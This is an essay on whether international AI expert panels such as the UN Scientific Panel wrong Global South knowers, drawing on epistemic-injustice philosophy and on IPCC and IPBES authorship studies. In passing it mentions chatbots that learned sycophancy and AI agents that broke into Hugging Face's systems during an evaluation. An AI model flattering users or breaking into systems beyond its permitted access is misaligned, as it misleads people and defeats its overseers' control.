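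The same gap affects safeguards against misuse. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It adds that a scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language. A safety team that tests only English requests about bank cards would miss both problems.

### Indigenous and local knowledge at IPBES

IPBES has gone further than other assessment bodies in using knowledge from outside universities. It aims to include what Indigenous peoples and local communities know about the places where they live, and much of that knowledge never appears in a journal.

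Guibrunet and colleagues describe how this worked in the values assessment. A task force and a support unit advised the authors, and some authors formed a liaison group to make sure every chapter took this knowledge into account. IPBES held three dialogues with about 160 participants from more than 50 countries. It also issued a global call in six languages, which brought in 420 contributions from 73 countries, a third of them from people who identified as Indigenous.

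The authors then used what they had learned to search the literature again. Besides "good living", for example, they searched for the South American term "Buen Vivir" and more than 20 related ideas, including "Ubuntu". They found work in Spanish, Portuguese and French that their original terms had missed. This step matters when experts have no equivalent term for a community's own concepts, a problem related to what philosophers call hermeneutical injustice. Where gaps remained, the authors invited contributors who had the missing knowledge. Outside reviewers and governments commented on two drafts, and the authors had to answer every comment.

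Indigenous contributions still made up just under 1% of the sources, or about 118 documents. That is a small share for so much effort, though it understates the effect of the process because the new search terms also brought in academic work.

Some difficulties are practical. Participants in the dialogues had to be able to travel, and contributors to the global call had to use one of the six UN languages. Guibrunet and colleagues acknowledge that the more powerful or vocal communities may have had too much influence. A harder problem they cite is that IPBES lacks guidelines for judging whether non-scientific work is valid. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, add that reconciling different knowledge systems makes assessments more complex.

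Velasco and colleagues nevertheless recommend that scientific panels make more use of local knowledge and companies' knowledge, provided they protect their integrity and avoid conflicts of interest. For AI, relevant local knowledge might come from medical interpreters, content moderators or market traders who deal with mobile-money fraud. The UN panel could invite them to submit cases, as IPBES did, without asking them to write a paper first.

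### Do looser rules make a report less reliable?

Peer review exists to catch mistakes and exaggeration, and assessments have suffered when authors relied on weaker sources. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation charity WWF, and no sound research supported it. The IPCC acknowledged the error in 2010, after critics had used it to attack the whole assessment. An AI panel that accepted unchecked stories could expose itself to similar attacks, and a government or company could respond to an open call by submitting large numbers of favourable ones.

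This is a good argument for checking sources, but a weak one for excluding communities in particular. The UN panel already accepts evidence without peer review, mostly from organisations with the staff to publish in English. Its report included the claim about the Russian health assistant and the loosely worded claim about the 118 countries on that basis. It would be inconsistent to accept a company's account of its own product but reject an interpreter's account of the product's output to a patient.

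How much checking a source needs depends on the claim it supports. One verified mistranslation is enough to show that a system can confuse antibiotics with insecticides. Even a thousand volunteered examples would not show how often this happens, because people rarely report correct translations. To estimate the error rate, researchers need a representative set of sentences and qualified people to judge the results. Local reports are therefore strong evidence that a problem exists and can help researchers decide what to measure, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

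Confirming even a single report requires someone to obtain the original text, find a second reader of the language, and rule out a typing error or a hoax. Without more staff or time than it had for the Preliminary Report, the UN panel could handle only a few such cases well.

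## The charge of epistemic injustice and the replies to it

A panel that has no time to check an interpreter's report of a dangerous mistranslation loses evidence. Some critics of AI governance think it also wrongs the interpreter. Philosophers use the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to people as knowers, when others give their word too little credit or lack the concepts to understand their experience. If expert bodies on AI treat people in the Global South this way, they have a reason to change even where the change would not affect their findings.

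### Fricker on credit and concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) gave the idea its standard form in *Testimonial Injustice*. She defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. Fricker thinks it crucial that the jurors sincerely disbelieve him because of their deep prejudice.

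Fricker defines testimonial injustice narrowly. In her example, an ethicist gives too little weight to a fellow ethicist's views on moral philosophy because a website lists him under medical sciences. He gets less credit than he deserves but suffers no injustice, even if the ethicist was careless when she looked him up. By this standard, a panel commits testimonial injustice if it marks down a study for being Brazilian, whereas missing the study because nobody searched in Portuguese is only poor work.

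Epistemic injustice can also affect written work. In another of Fricker's examples, the referees of a scientific journal have a dogmatic prejudice against one research method, so they give too little credit to anyone who uses it. She calls this injustice "incidental" because the prejudice doesn't affect its victims in other parts of life, such as in court or the job market. Racial prejudice does, which makes Robinson's case "systematic". Members of an AI panel could commit the first kind by distrusting interviews because they were trained to work with test scores, or the second by distrusting a report because it comes from Lagos.

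Suppose a team at Stanford and a team in Lagos test the same hiring system with the same methods and find the same bias. An expert panel cites the Stanford result but wants the Lagos result replicated first. This may be innocent. Fricker accepts that hearers need rules of thumb to judge strangers, and a panel can reasonably put more trust in a laboratory whose earlier results have held up. It looks much more like an injustice if the panel would have accepted the same result without replication from an equally unknown laboratory in Denmark.

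Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, arises before anyone judges a speaker's credibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives her example of sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women knew that some behaviour at work distressed them but struggled to explain it to an employer, or even to themselves. This gap hurt the women but not the harassers. Fricker considers it unjust because women had too little power to help form the concepts everyone used. She holds that no individual commits this kind of injustice, because it is purely structural.

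In an expert panel, the equivalent is a harm that has no name in the agreed risk categories. Marie-Therese Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, writes that the government's Smart ID reminds some South Africans of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate people by race. A reviewer who takes "privacy" to mean that data does not leak could examine a well-secured identity system and find no harm to report.

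### Dotson on silence

The South Africans in Png's example have words for what worries them, so the gap in understanding is the reviewer's. The American philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this contributory injustice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) summarises her idea as powerful groups dismissing marginalised people's interpretations or forcing them into the dominant framework. A reviewer who files the South African objection under "data security" has misunderstood it, even after listening to it.

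Dotson also describes two ways in which an audience silences a speaker, both quoted in *Feminists We Love*, The Feminist Wire's interview with her. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything. In testimonial smothering, speakers limit their testimony to what the audience has shown it can understand. Dotson traces her interest in silence to her family becoming homeless when she was 15. Even people who were willing to help did not understand what she told them, and she eventually stopped talking.

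Quieting might occur on a panel when the chair thanks a member for her comment and the next speaker carries on as if she had not made it. Smothering is harder to spot. For example, a member might have interviewed people in her city who label violent images for AI companies. When she raised their injuries before, her colleagues called the interviews anecdotes, so now she talks about test scores instead. *'Testimonial Throttling' and Epistemic Injustice* lists Dotson's three conditions for smothering. The testimony must be risky for the speaker, the audience must have shown that it cannot understand the subject, and this failure must come, or seem to come, from "pernicious ignorance", meaning ignorance that does harm. The member's case fits if she could lose her colleagues' respect by speaking up again. A member who keeps quiet for fear of her own government has a different problem, which better-informed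 colleagues would not solve.

Neither kind of silence leaves much trace. The UN Scientific Panel's "broad consensus" could include people who gave up.

### Decolonial critics of AI

Decolonial writers argue that the hierarchies of European empires outlasted the empires, including the hierarchy of whose knowledge counts. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) brought this argument to AI research and proposed three tactics: a technical practice in which researchers criticise their own assumptions, "reverse tutelage", and renewed political and emotional ties between communities. In reverse tutelage, people who usually teach learn from those they usually instruct. On an expert panel, for example, content moderators might brief computer scientists on what safety filters miss.

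Png's later paper, on governance, criticises a "paradox of participation" more than the Global South's absence. In this paradox, an institution includes people in the right proportions but leaves control of the money, the agenda and the decisions unchanged. She also lists harms that Southern writers discuss and mainstream AI governance neglects. These include companies testing unfinished products where the law is weak, and paying data labellers little while giving them few protections. Hardware also damages the places where its materials are mined and where it ends up as electronic waste.

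Png wants Global South actors to have three formal roles. They would challenge governance arrangements that exclude people, interpret risks and harms as experts in their own right, and offer other models of governance, such as sharing decisions with the communities a technology affects. A seat on a panel gives them at most the role of interpreting risks and harms.

TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* makes a similar criticism of the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris. It reports the conclusion, from a series of meetings with more than 500 participants, that civil society's part in these processes, particularly the Global South's, "remains largely symbolic". But summits are political events, and Png wrote before any of the three expert bodies existed, so applying this criticism to scientific assessments requires further argument.

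### The charge in steps

None of these critics sets out the argument in quite this form, but their work can support the following version.

1. AI causes different harms in different places, and people who live with a harm often know things about it that outsiders do not.
2. International expert bodies take most of their writers and evidence from institutions in a few rich or powerful countries.
3. These bodies give knowledge from elsewhere too little credit, or fit it into categories that people elsewhere had no part in making.
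4. They do so because of prejudice or unequal power, and not because the knowledge is less reliable or less relevant.
5. Anyone whose knowledge goes unheard or misunderstood for such reasons suffers a wrong as a knower.

Therefore, international AI expert bodies commit or prolong epistemic injustice against people in the Global South.

The first premise has good support. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India. In all three, services that did well on Western tests did much worse with Indian faces or voices.

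The evidence for the second premise is also strong, although it fits the Safety Report's writers better than the UN panel, whose members have 37 nationalities. Critics often support the premise with the wrong numbers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) repeats the older count of 118 countries and adds an index in which only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the main AI safety declarations. Both figures cover governments' signatures, not the authorship of assessments.

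The third premise combines two claims. There is fairly good evidence for the first, that the panels' categories fit poorly. The 2026 Safety Report, for instance, leaves out environmental harm, which is high on Png's list, though the report's scope was set partly to divide the work with the UN. There is much less evidence for the second, that panels give too little credit to what Southern researchers tell them. Png writes that elite institutions in Western Europe, North America and China have more legitimacy than they should when they define AI's harms, but she does not measure this. Nobody has compared how these panels treat similar studies from different countries. The UN panel's use of research on Tigrinya is slight evidence against the second claim.

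Critics mostly assume the fourth premise. A panel can overlook good research because its members are in a hurry, search only in English or have never heard of the institution, and Fricker would call much of that innocent error. To establish hermeneutical injustice, critics have to show that a category is missing because the people who needed it had no power to add it, but they don't need to find a prejudiced panel member. *An Interview with Miranda Fricker* (2018) includes a looser version of her idea, that some kind of injustice occurs when a more powerful group's perspective eclipses another's. Much writing on AI governance seems to rely on something like this version, which is easier to satisfy but makes the accusation milder.

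The fifth premise is a moral claim, so counting members or citations cannot settle it. Fricker defends it by arguing that giving knowledge to others is an essential part of being human, so denying someone this capacity insults them as a person. Few replies to the charge dispute this.

The charge is therefore much better supported as a complaint about categories than as a complaint about prejudice.

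### A "system from nowhere"

Two responses to the UN panel's Preliminary Report are complaints about categories. Both came out in the weeks after its publication.

Feminist philosophers hold that knowledge is situated, meaning that it reflects the knower's particular perspective (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*). They are suspicious of a "view from nowhere", a description that seems to come from no one in particular. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) adapts the phrase to technology, arguing that the panel describes AI as a "system from nowhere", as if no one in particular had built it.

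Salvaggio's main evidence is the wording of official definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also left out "human-defined" but still described systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or design.

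The same habit appears in the panel's account of harms. The panel writes that chatbots "developed sycophancy", the tendency to flatter users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the chatbots on people's ratings, which strengthened the tendency, and that executives then released them. Salvaggio also finds no significant discussion in the report of the people who label data and moderate content. Human-labelled data appears there mainly as a bottleneck for developers.

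This is a good criticism of the definition but too harsh on the report as a whole. In a passage Salvaggio quotes, the panel names "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm. The claim that the panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour is also not quite right, because developers choose how to train a model but often neither want nor foresee what it then does. A useful account of the breach of Hugging Face's systems would say both that AI agents broke in and that OpenAI was evaluating them at the time. As Salvaggio points out, the IPCC has stated for years that human activity causes global warming, so a scientific body can assign responsibility without giving up its neutrality.

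The criticism raises a concern about epistemic injustice because a panel whose account of AI begins with the finished system has little reason to ask data workers, many of whom live in the Global South, what they know. Terms such as "data labour" already exist, so the problem is closer to Dotson's contributory injustice than to a missing concept. People from 37 countries agreed to the definition, which counts against the expectation that diversity of nationality will solve the problem.

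The Manushya Foundation, a Southeast Asian human rights group, objects to the report's neutrality in stronger terms. It calls the report a "citation collage" and complains that the panel documents the concentration of wealth and computing power without naming ownership as the problem. For example, the panel asks who captures the surplus from AI but does not answer. The group also faults the panel for comparing states. It argues that a call-centre worker in Manila and a laid-off customer service agent in London have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the company whose model replaced them.

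Some of this criticism asks the panel to exceed its mandate. The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy, and whether to remove the profit motive is a political choice. The panel could give more detail on who owns the largest computing clusters, since that is a factual question. It did not ignore ownership entirely, because it reported that private firms build most notable models.

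The statement does not fit the charge of epistemic injustice very well. The group accepts that "the science is real" and says that the problem was never a lack of evidence. If so, the panel had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or was too timid to draw one. The comparison of Manila and London also suggests that a panel could have perfect regional balance and still include nobody who has lost a job to AI.

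### Where the expertise is

Defenders of the expert bodies can reply that members and sources come from a few countries because most of the expertise is there. A panel on glaciers would include few people from Senegal, and hardly anyone would call that an injustice. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* sets out related arguments for keeping governance talks small: a small group agrees more quickly, and most of the risk comes from the few countries that host the leading developers.

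GovAI's points apply more to negotiations than to assessments. The countries that build AI systems may be able to reduce much of the risk by agreeing among themselves, but people in other countries also find out what the systems do. Even in negotiations, wide involvement can be defended without a claim of injustice. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the best argument for it may be effectiveness, since a regime that bad actors can escape by moving elsewhere will not work.

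The reply about expertise is partly right. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits or assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no full independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, so a panel that wanted to cite one from Ghana could not have done so. Britain alone has 524 firms that sell AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems work as they should.

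Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage is a funding problem more than a capacity problem, because auditors appear where someone requires audits and pays for them. Governments have found money for AI itself. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, and Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028, with less than 0.5% of it for oversight. Some knowledge also exists but is inaccessible. An audit of a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risk found that in practice it detected poverty. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but it remains unpublished. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access.

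Both researchers write for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would gain if funders required more of them. They also wrongly attribute the Safety Report to the international network of AI safety institutes. But they list the audits they counted, so anyone can check the total, and their explanation is plausible.

If they are right, governments and funders are more to blame than the panels, because panels can't cite research that nobody has funded. A panel is still responsible for how it describes the gap. A hurried reader may take "nobody has looked for harm in Ghana" to mean "we found no evidence of harm in Ghana", which is a different finding.

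The shortage is also a weaker excuse for a panel's membership than for its sources. The UN panel had far more applicants than seats, and they came from most of the world's countries. Many people outside the United States and China have seen a frontier model fail in a clinic, though few have trained one, and both kinds of experience can count as expertise.

### Whether the finder matters

Another reply is that a scientific finding is true or false regardless of who makes it. If a translation system confuses antibiotics with insecticides, it does so whether the tester is Swiss or Eritrean. On this view, a panel should judge the evidence without regard to who produced it.

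Helen Longino's 1996 essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* offers an answer that does not make truth depend on identity. She accepts that observation and experiment are the firmest grounds for judging a theory. But data alone never settle which theory is right. Researchers who observe that two things occur together, for example, need background assumptions to conclude that one causes the other. People with different assumptions can take the same data as evidence for different theories.

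Suppose, for example, that the child-welfare system's high scores match later visits by social workers. An analyst who assumes that social workers visit the children most at risk will conclude that the system predicts mistreatment. One who knows that they visit poor neighbourhoods more often, whatever happens in the homes there, will conclude that it predicts poverty. More data of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. Someone has to notice the assumption, and people who all share it are unlikely to notice it.

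Objectivity, for Longino, is therefore something that a community achieves through criticism, and she sets four conditions for it:

- The community has public forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- It changes its beliefs in response to criticism, and does not merely put up with dissent.
- It has public standards to which critics can appeal.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from a dialogue among all relevant perspectives and not from power or exclusion.

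By these conditions, the UN panel's membership may be its smallest problem. The panel has published no rules for weighing evidence, so critics have no standard to hold it to, and it seems to have consulted few outsiders before its first report. It will be clearer after the 2027 report whether the panel changes its mind in response to criticism. The panel's definition of AI would be an easy test, because Salvaggio's objection is specific and the panel could either accept it or explain why it doesn't.

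Longino's fourth condition imposes "duties of inclusion", but it does not require the community to treat everyone as an equal authority on every matter, regardless of training or record. A nurse's view of how a model represents words internally, for example, need not count for much. Longino's conditions support seats for people who would question different assumptions, whatever their nationality.

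The reply is sound for a single measurement but much weaker for an assessment. Panel members rarely dispute whether a system made a particular error, but they do argue about which errors to look for, what the errors mean and how far a result from one country applies to another. Their background assumptions matter for all three questions.

### Who can speak for a region

The hardest reply to answer comes from Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who has much sympathy for the critics. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he accepts that marginalised people are often better placed to know certain things, but he objects to a common way of acting on that idea, which he calls deference. People in a powerful room "pass the mic" to whoever in it belongs to the right social category, regardless of what that person has lived through or knows.

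Táíwò objects that the people in the room got there through schools, visas and jobs that kept most of their group out, so they are likely to differ from the people they are expected to represent. He uses himself as an example. American immigration law favoured skilled workers like his Nigerian parents, and their advantages helped him become a professor. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Táíwò calls it "elite capture" when a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

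Expert panels draw from an even narrower group than universities do. Members of the UN panel needed a strong CV, good English and enough financial security to work unpaid for three years. A professor from Dakar does not know what a Senegalese data labeller knows just because both are Senegalese. These requirements do not make the members worse scientists, and some of them have worked closely with poorer communities.

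Deference can also harm the person who receives it. Fricker thinks that testimonial injustice nearly always involves too little credit. Emmalon Davis (2016) argues in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* that too much credit can also be unjust when it rests on a stereotype. Davis calls one such harm "compulsory representation". If colleagues turn to the only Ethiopian on a panel whenever Africa comes up, they credit her with knowledge of more than fifty countries and may forget to ask about her research.

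Táíwò's alternative is to build new rooms, and he illustrates it with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city switched its water supply to the Flint River, and within a month residents noticed discoloured, bad-smelling water. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that it was safe. The agency later produced a report that kept the reported lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and worked with outside scientists who had laboratories to show that the report was false. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was African American, like many of the people who drank the water, but having him in charge did not protect them the way being able to test the water did.

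Png could accept most of Táíwò's argument. Her paradox of participation is a similar warning, and she notes that governments and citizens in the Global South often want different things, citing the Kenyan groups that took their government to court over a national identity system. Táíwò's argument therefore does not refute the charge of epistemic injustice, but it undermines the most popular remedy, because a few more seats for the Global South's most successful scientists would do little to end any such injustice.

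The elite capture argument can be taken too far. A government or company that wants less scrutiny could use it to dismiss any critic with a degree. Táíwò himself says that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else in the room. A panel with three members who work in Africa is still better placed to hear about African problems than a panel with none.

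### What an institution could change

Fricker's own remedies are virtues of the hearer, who notices how prejudice may be affecting a judgement and corrects for it. When a speaker struggles to explain something, a good hearer considers that the shared vocabulary, rather than the speaker, may be at fault. This is good advice for a conversation, but an institution can't count on 40 busy people to follow it in every meeting, so it needs procedures as well.

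A panel could test itself for testimonial injustice. The secretariat could remove author names, institutions and countries from fifty sources and ask reviewers to rate the quality of each. Other reviewers would rate the same sources with those details left in. If studies from African or South Asian institutions got lower ratings only when reviewers knew where they came from, the panel would have direct evidence of the bias that critics now have to assume. If the ratings matched, the panel would have a good answer to those critics. Reviewers would recognise a few famous papers, but probably too few to invalidate the test.

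To reduce silencing, a chair can ask every member for a written view before discussion starts, so that nobody has to judge first what the others are ready to hear. Having the secretariat circulate these views without names would protect members less than it seems to, because a comment about Addis Ababa has only one likely author on the UN panel. Assigning at least two people with relevant experience to each subject would help more, since colleagues would find it harder to treat one person's view as an oddity when a second person could speak from similar experience.

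Addressing hermeneutical gaps requires changing the categories themselves. When a panel invites people to submit cases, it could ask them to describe what happened before they choose a type of risk from a list. It could then publish the cases that fit no category and use them to revise the list each year. For contributory injustice, where contributors already have a name for the harm, the panel could email them the draft passage and ask whether their point is still in it. If they still disagree, the panel could print both versions.

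Tokenism is harder for a panel to fix on its own, because most of the missing people lack the time, money or data to take part. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charitable foundations to require independent evaluations of the AI projects they fund. This would do for other places roughly what the sampling kits did for Flint. The UN panel can't commission these evaluations, but it could list the kinds of public systems that nobody has examined.

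Whoever invites contributions should pay for them. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists "epistemic exploitation" as an injustice in which marginalised people do too much of the work of informing everyone else. A content moderator who spends two days documenting a failure for a panel should therefore be paid for two days' work. The UN panel's members are themselves unpaid, so they would have to persuade a donor to give the moderator pay that they don't receive.

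## When wider membership changes conclusions, in theory and in climate and biodiversity work

Paying a content moderator for two days' work is fair even if it changes nothing in the panel's report. The claim that wider membership makes a report more accurate is a separate one, and simple statistics show when it should hold. The climate and biodiversity panels have had years to broaden their membership, so we can examine what changed in their reports and why.

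### Shared errors

Suppose a panel estimates a single number, such as the share of medical messages that a translation system gets wrong, by averaging the estimates of its n members. Each member's errors average zero over many questions and have variance s², which measures how far their estimates usually fall from the truth. Any two members' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, one member's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, all members make the same error.

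The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Taking the average divides the total by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding members shrinks only the part that contains n. The shared error, rs², stays the same however many people join.

| Members | Correlation of errors | Variance of the panel's error |
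|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55s² |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.51s² |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.28s² |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.22s² |

Quadrupling the panel from ten people to forty barely helps if the correlation, r, stays at 0.5. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 do much better than forty with a correlation of 0.5.

New members can improve the result even if they are worse judges than the old ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 members trained in one research tradition and 20 in another, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. The variance of the panel's average is then 0.26s², about half of what it would be if all 40 shared a tradition. The second group could have nearly three times the error variance of the first, and the mixed panel would still do better than 40 members from the first tradition. Zero correlation is optimistic, though, because everyone on an AI panel reads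 some of the same papers. If the correlation between the groups is 0.3 and both have equally good judges, the variance is 0.41s².

The formula does not include nationality. A member from a new country lowers r if she makes different mistakes from her colleagues, but she may not if she trained in the same laboratories and relies on the same English-language studies. Nobody seems to have measured r for an AI panel. Panels also argue about wording more often than they average numbers, and people who talk before making up their minds may share more errors. The formula also leaves out any bias that all members share on every question, which averaging would not remove.

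### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the bolder claim that a group picked at random can beat a group of the best individuals. Their best-known evidence is a computer simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle each have a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver looks for a high value using three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value and stops when none does. The next solver then starts from that point, and the group finishes when no member can improve on the result.

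| Group size | Longest possible step | Average score of the best solvers | Average score of random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Hong and Page's explanation is that the best solvers use similar steps and so get stuck in the same places. But the solvers in the random groups were only slightly less able. In one run, the best solver in the population scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. An expert panel faces a similar choice only if its candidates are about equally good, as the UN Scientific Panel's 2,600 applicants may have been.

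Hong and Page also offered a theorem that a random group of problem solvers will outperform an equally large group of top performers if the pool is large enough. Its main assumptions are that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can find an improvement, and that one solver is better than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because it needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that even the corrected version does little more than restate its assumptions, and she illustrated this with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the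 "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. By assumption, all six together always find the answer and the best one alone sometimes doesn't. The random group therefore wins, but a real expert body can't appoint fifty copies of the same person.

Thompson reproduced the simulation too. The groups she chose for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity itself had caused the good results, those groups should have done best.

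The theorem is therefore not a reason to appoint anyone. The intuition behind it still holds, since people who get stuck in the same place cannot help each other, but a selector cannot use it to decide how much skill to give up for how much variety. Reijula and Kuorikoski re-examined the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Hong and Page limited their result to differences in how people represent and solve problems, and warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust.

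Much of the argument about expert panels is over the choice of questions and values, which neither the variance formula nor the Hong–Page model covers. The formula assumes that there is one true number and that the panel has already decided to estimate it. The model assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better.

### What can change in a report

The facts in a report on heat deaths change if the estimate rises from 10,000 to 20,000. Its framing changes if the authors describe the same deaths as a failure of housing instead of an effect of the weather. Its values change if they start to give a death in Chad the same weight as a death in France, and its topics change if they add a chapter on farm workers.

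The mathematics of shared errors applies only to the facts. New members may well change the other three, but the result cannot be checked for accuracy against a true value. A new topic can bring in facts that nobody had looked for, and then both arguments apply.

An expert body's reports can also change after its membership broadens for reasons other than the new members. Governments may have demanded the change, or researchers may have learned something. For example, the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990 and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021. Its authors became much more international in between, but longer temperature records and better research on clouds and ancient climates explain the narrower range well enough.

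### Who writes for the IPCC

*Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) counted expert authors by country in the panel's first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. Europeans and North Americans made up more than 75% of the 4,394 authors. About 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author.

The researchers then ran a regression and found that income per person, population, university education and use of English were all associated with having more authors. English-speaking developing countries had 2.5 times as much participation as other developing countries. Small island states in Oceania, which could lose a great deal to rising seas, had the largest shortfall. African countries had more authors than expected from their wealth and population, while Asian and South American countries had fewer.

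The share of IPCC authors based in the Global South has more than doubled since 1990. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* reports that fewer than 20% of the 1990 report's roughly 100 authors worked at institutions there. For the seventh assessment, due by 2029, Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, puts the share at a record 42%, or about half when counted by citizenship. The IPCC (2025) reports 51% for the 664 experts it appointed, but its category also includes countries with economies in transition, such as some in Eastern Europe.

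Where authors trained may matter more for r than where they now work. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al., 2016) studied the people who wrote the fifth assessment's report on mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. It used their CVs to map where they had studied and worked, their disciplines, and who had published with whom. American and British institutions dominated as training sites. Corbera's blog post about the study, *Who writes international climate change reports?*, points out that the authors officially represented a much more varied set of countries. A small number of them regularly wrote papers together, and scholars from the humanities were almost absent. The researchers concluded that wider geographic participation might add fewer new viewpoints than people had assumed.

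This is the closest thing to evidence about r in an assessment body, and it suggests that r may be higher than a list of nationalities implies. It is indirect, though, since two economists with doctorates from the same American university may still disagree about carbon taxes, and one who then spends twenty years in Delhi will have learned things the other hasn't.

Neither study tests whether IPCC authors' origins changed the panel's findings. *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* reviews research that links uneven authorship to gaps in the assessed knowledge about some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a country that spends little on science will have few candidates for authorship and few published studies.

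### Home governments and the wording of a summary

The best direct evidence that authorship affects an IPCC text concerns authors' national ties. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) examined the 2022 Summary for Policymakers on mitigation, which governments approved line by line. They matched 3,646 government comments on the draft to the authors responsible for each passage. They counted an author's country as the one where the author worked, because they expected authors to care about the government that influences their careers.

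The predicted chance that a passage's authors would act on a country's comment was 43% if none of them was an academic working at a university in that country, and 63% if about a third were. Crippa and Bayer controlled for some countries sending better comments and some passages attracting more changes, so neither explains the gap. The effect was strongest for academics and close to zero for authors outside research, including ministry staff, which makes direct orders from governments an unlikely cause. Crippa and Bayer think that academics favour their home governments to improve their chances of appointments and research money.

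Their data do not exclude a more innocent explanation. An author in Brazil may find a Brazilian comment easier to understand, or know the study behind it. Their own survey experiment also gives some reason for doubt. They showed IPCC authors six invented comments, half of them labelled as coming from the author's home government, and the label did not make acceptance more likely. But only 167 authors took part, when the researchers needed about 400, and each author decided alone instead of in a team.

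If the result holds, membership changes the text, though hardly in the way the accuracy argument predicts. Including authors from more countries would spread influence over the wording more evenly but would not necessarily make it more correct. Governments do not submit line-by-line comments to the UN Scientific Panel, so influence cannot work through such comments there, but the career incentives still apply.

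### The value of a life in 1995

A dispute over the IPCC's second report plainly exposed the values inside an assessment. Economists were reviewing estimates of the monetary damage from climate change so that governments could compare it with the cost of cutting emissions. Many of the studies put a price on deaths. According to the journalist Fred Pearce's *Global row over value of human life* (1995), the values ranged from $1.5 million for a person in the richest countries to $100,000 for one in the poorer countries.

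These figures came from what people would pay to avoid a small risk. The IPCC explained the calculation in its next assessment, in 2001. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, they would together pay $1 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the "value of a statistical life" is $1 million. People with a fifteenth of the income might pay only 67 cents for the same protection, which gives a value of about $67,000. The method measures ability to pay along with fear of death, so it produces lower values for poor people almost automatically.

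A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose climate change kills 10,000 people in rich countries, which have a fifth of the world's population, and 90,000 in poor ones.

| Rule for valuing a death | Value in rich countries | Value in poor countries | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to income | $1.5 million | $100,000 | $24 billion |
| World average for everyone | $380,000 | $380,000 | $38 billion |
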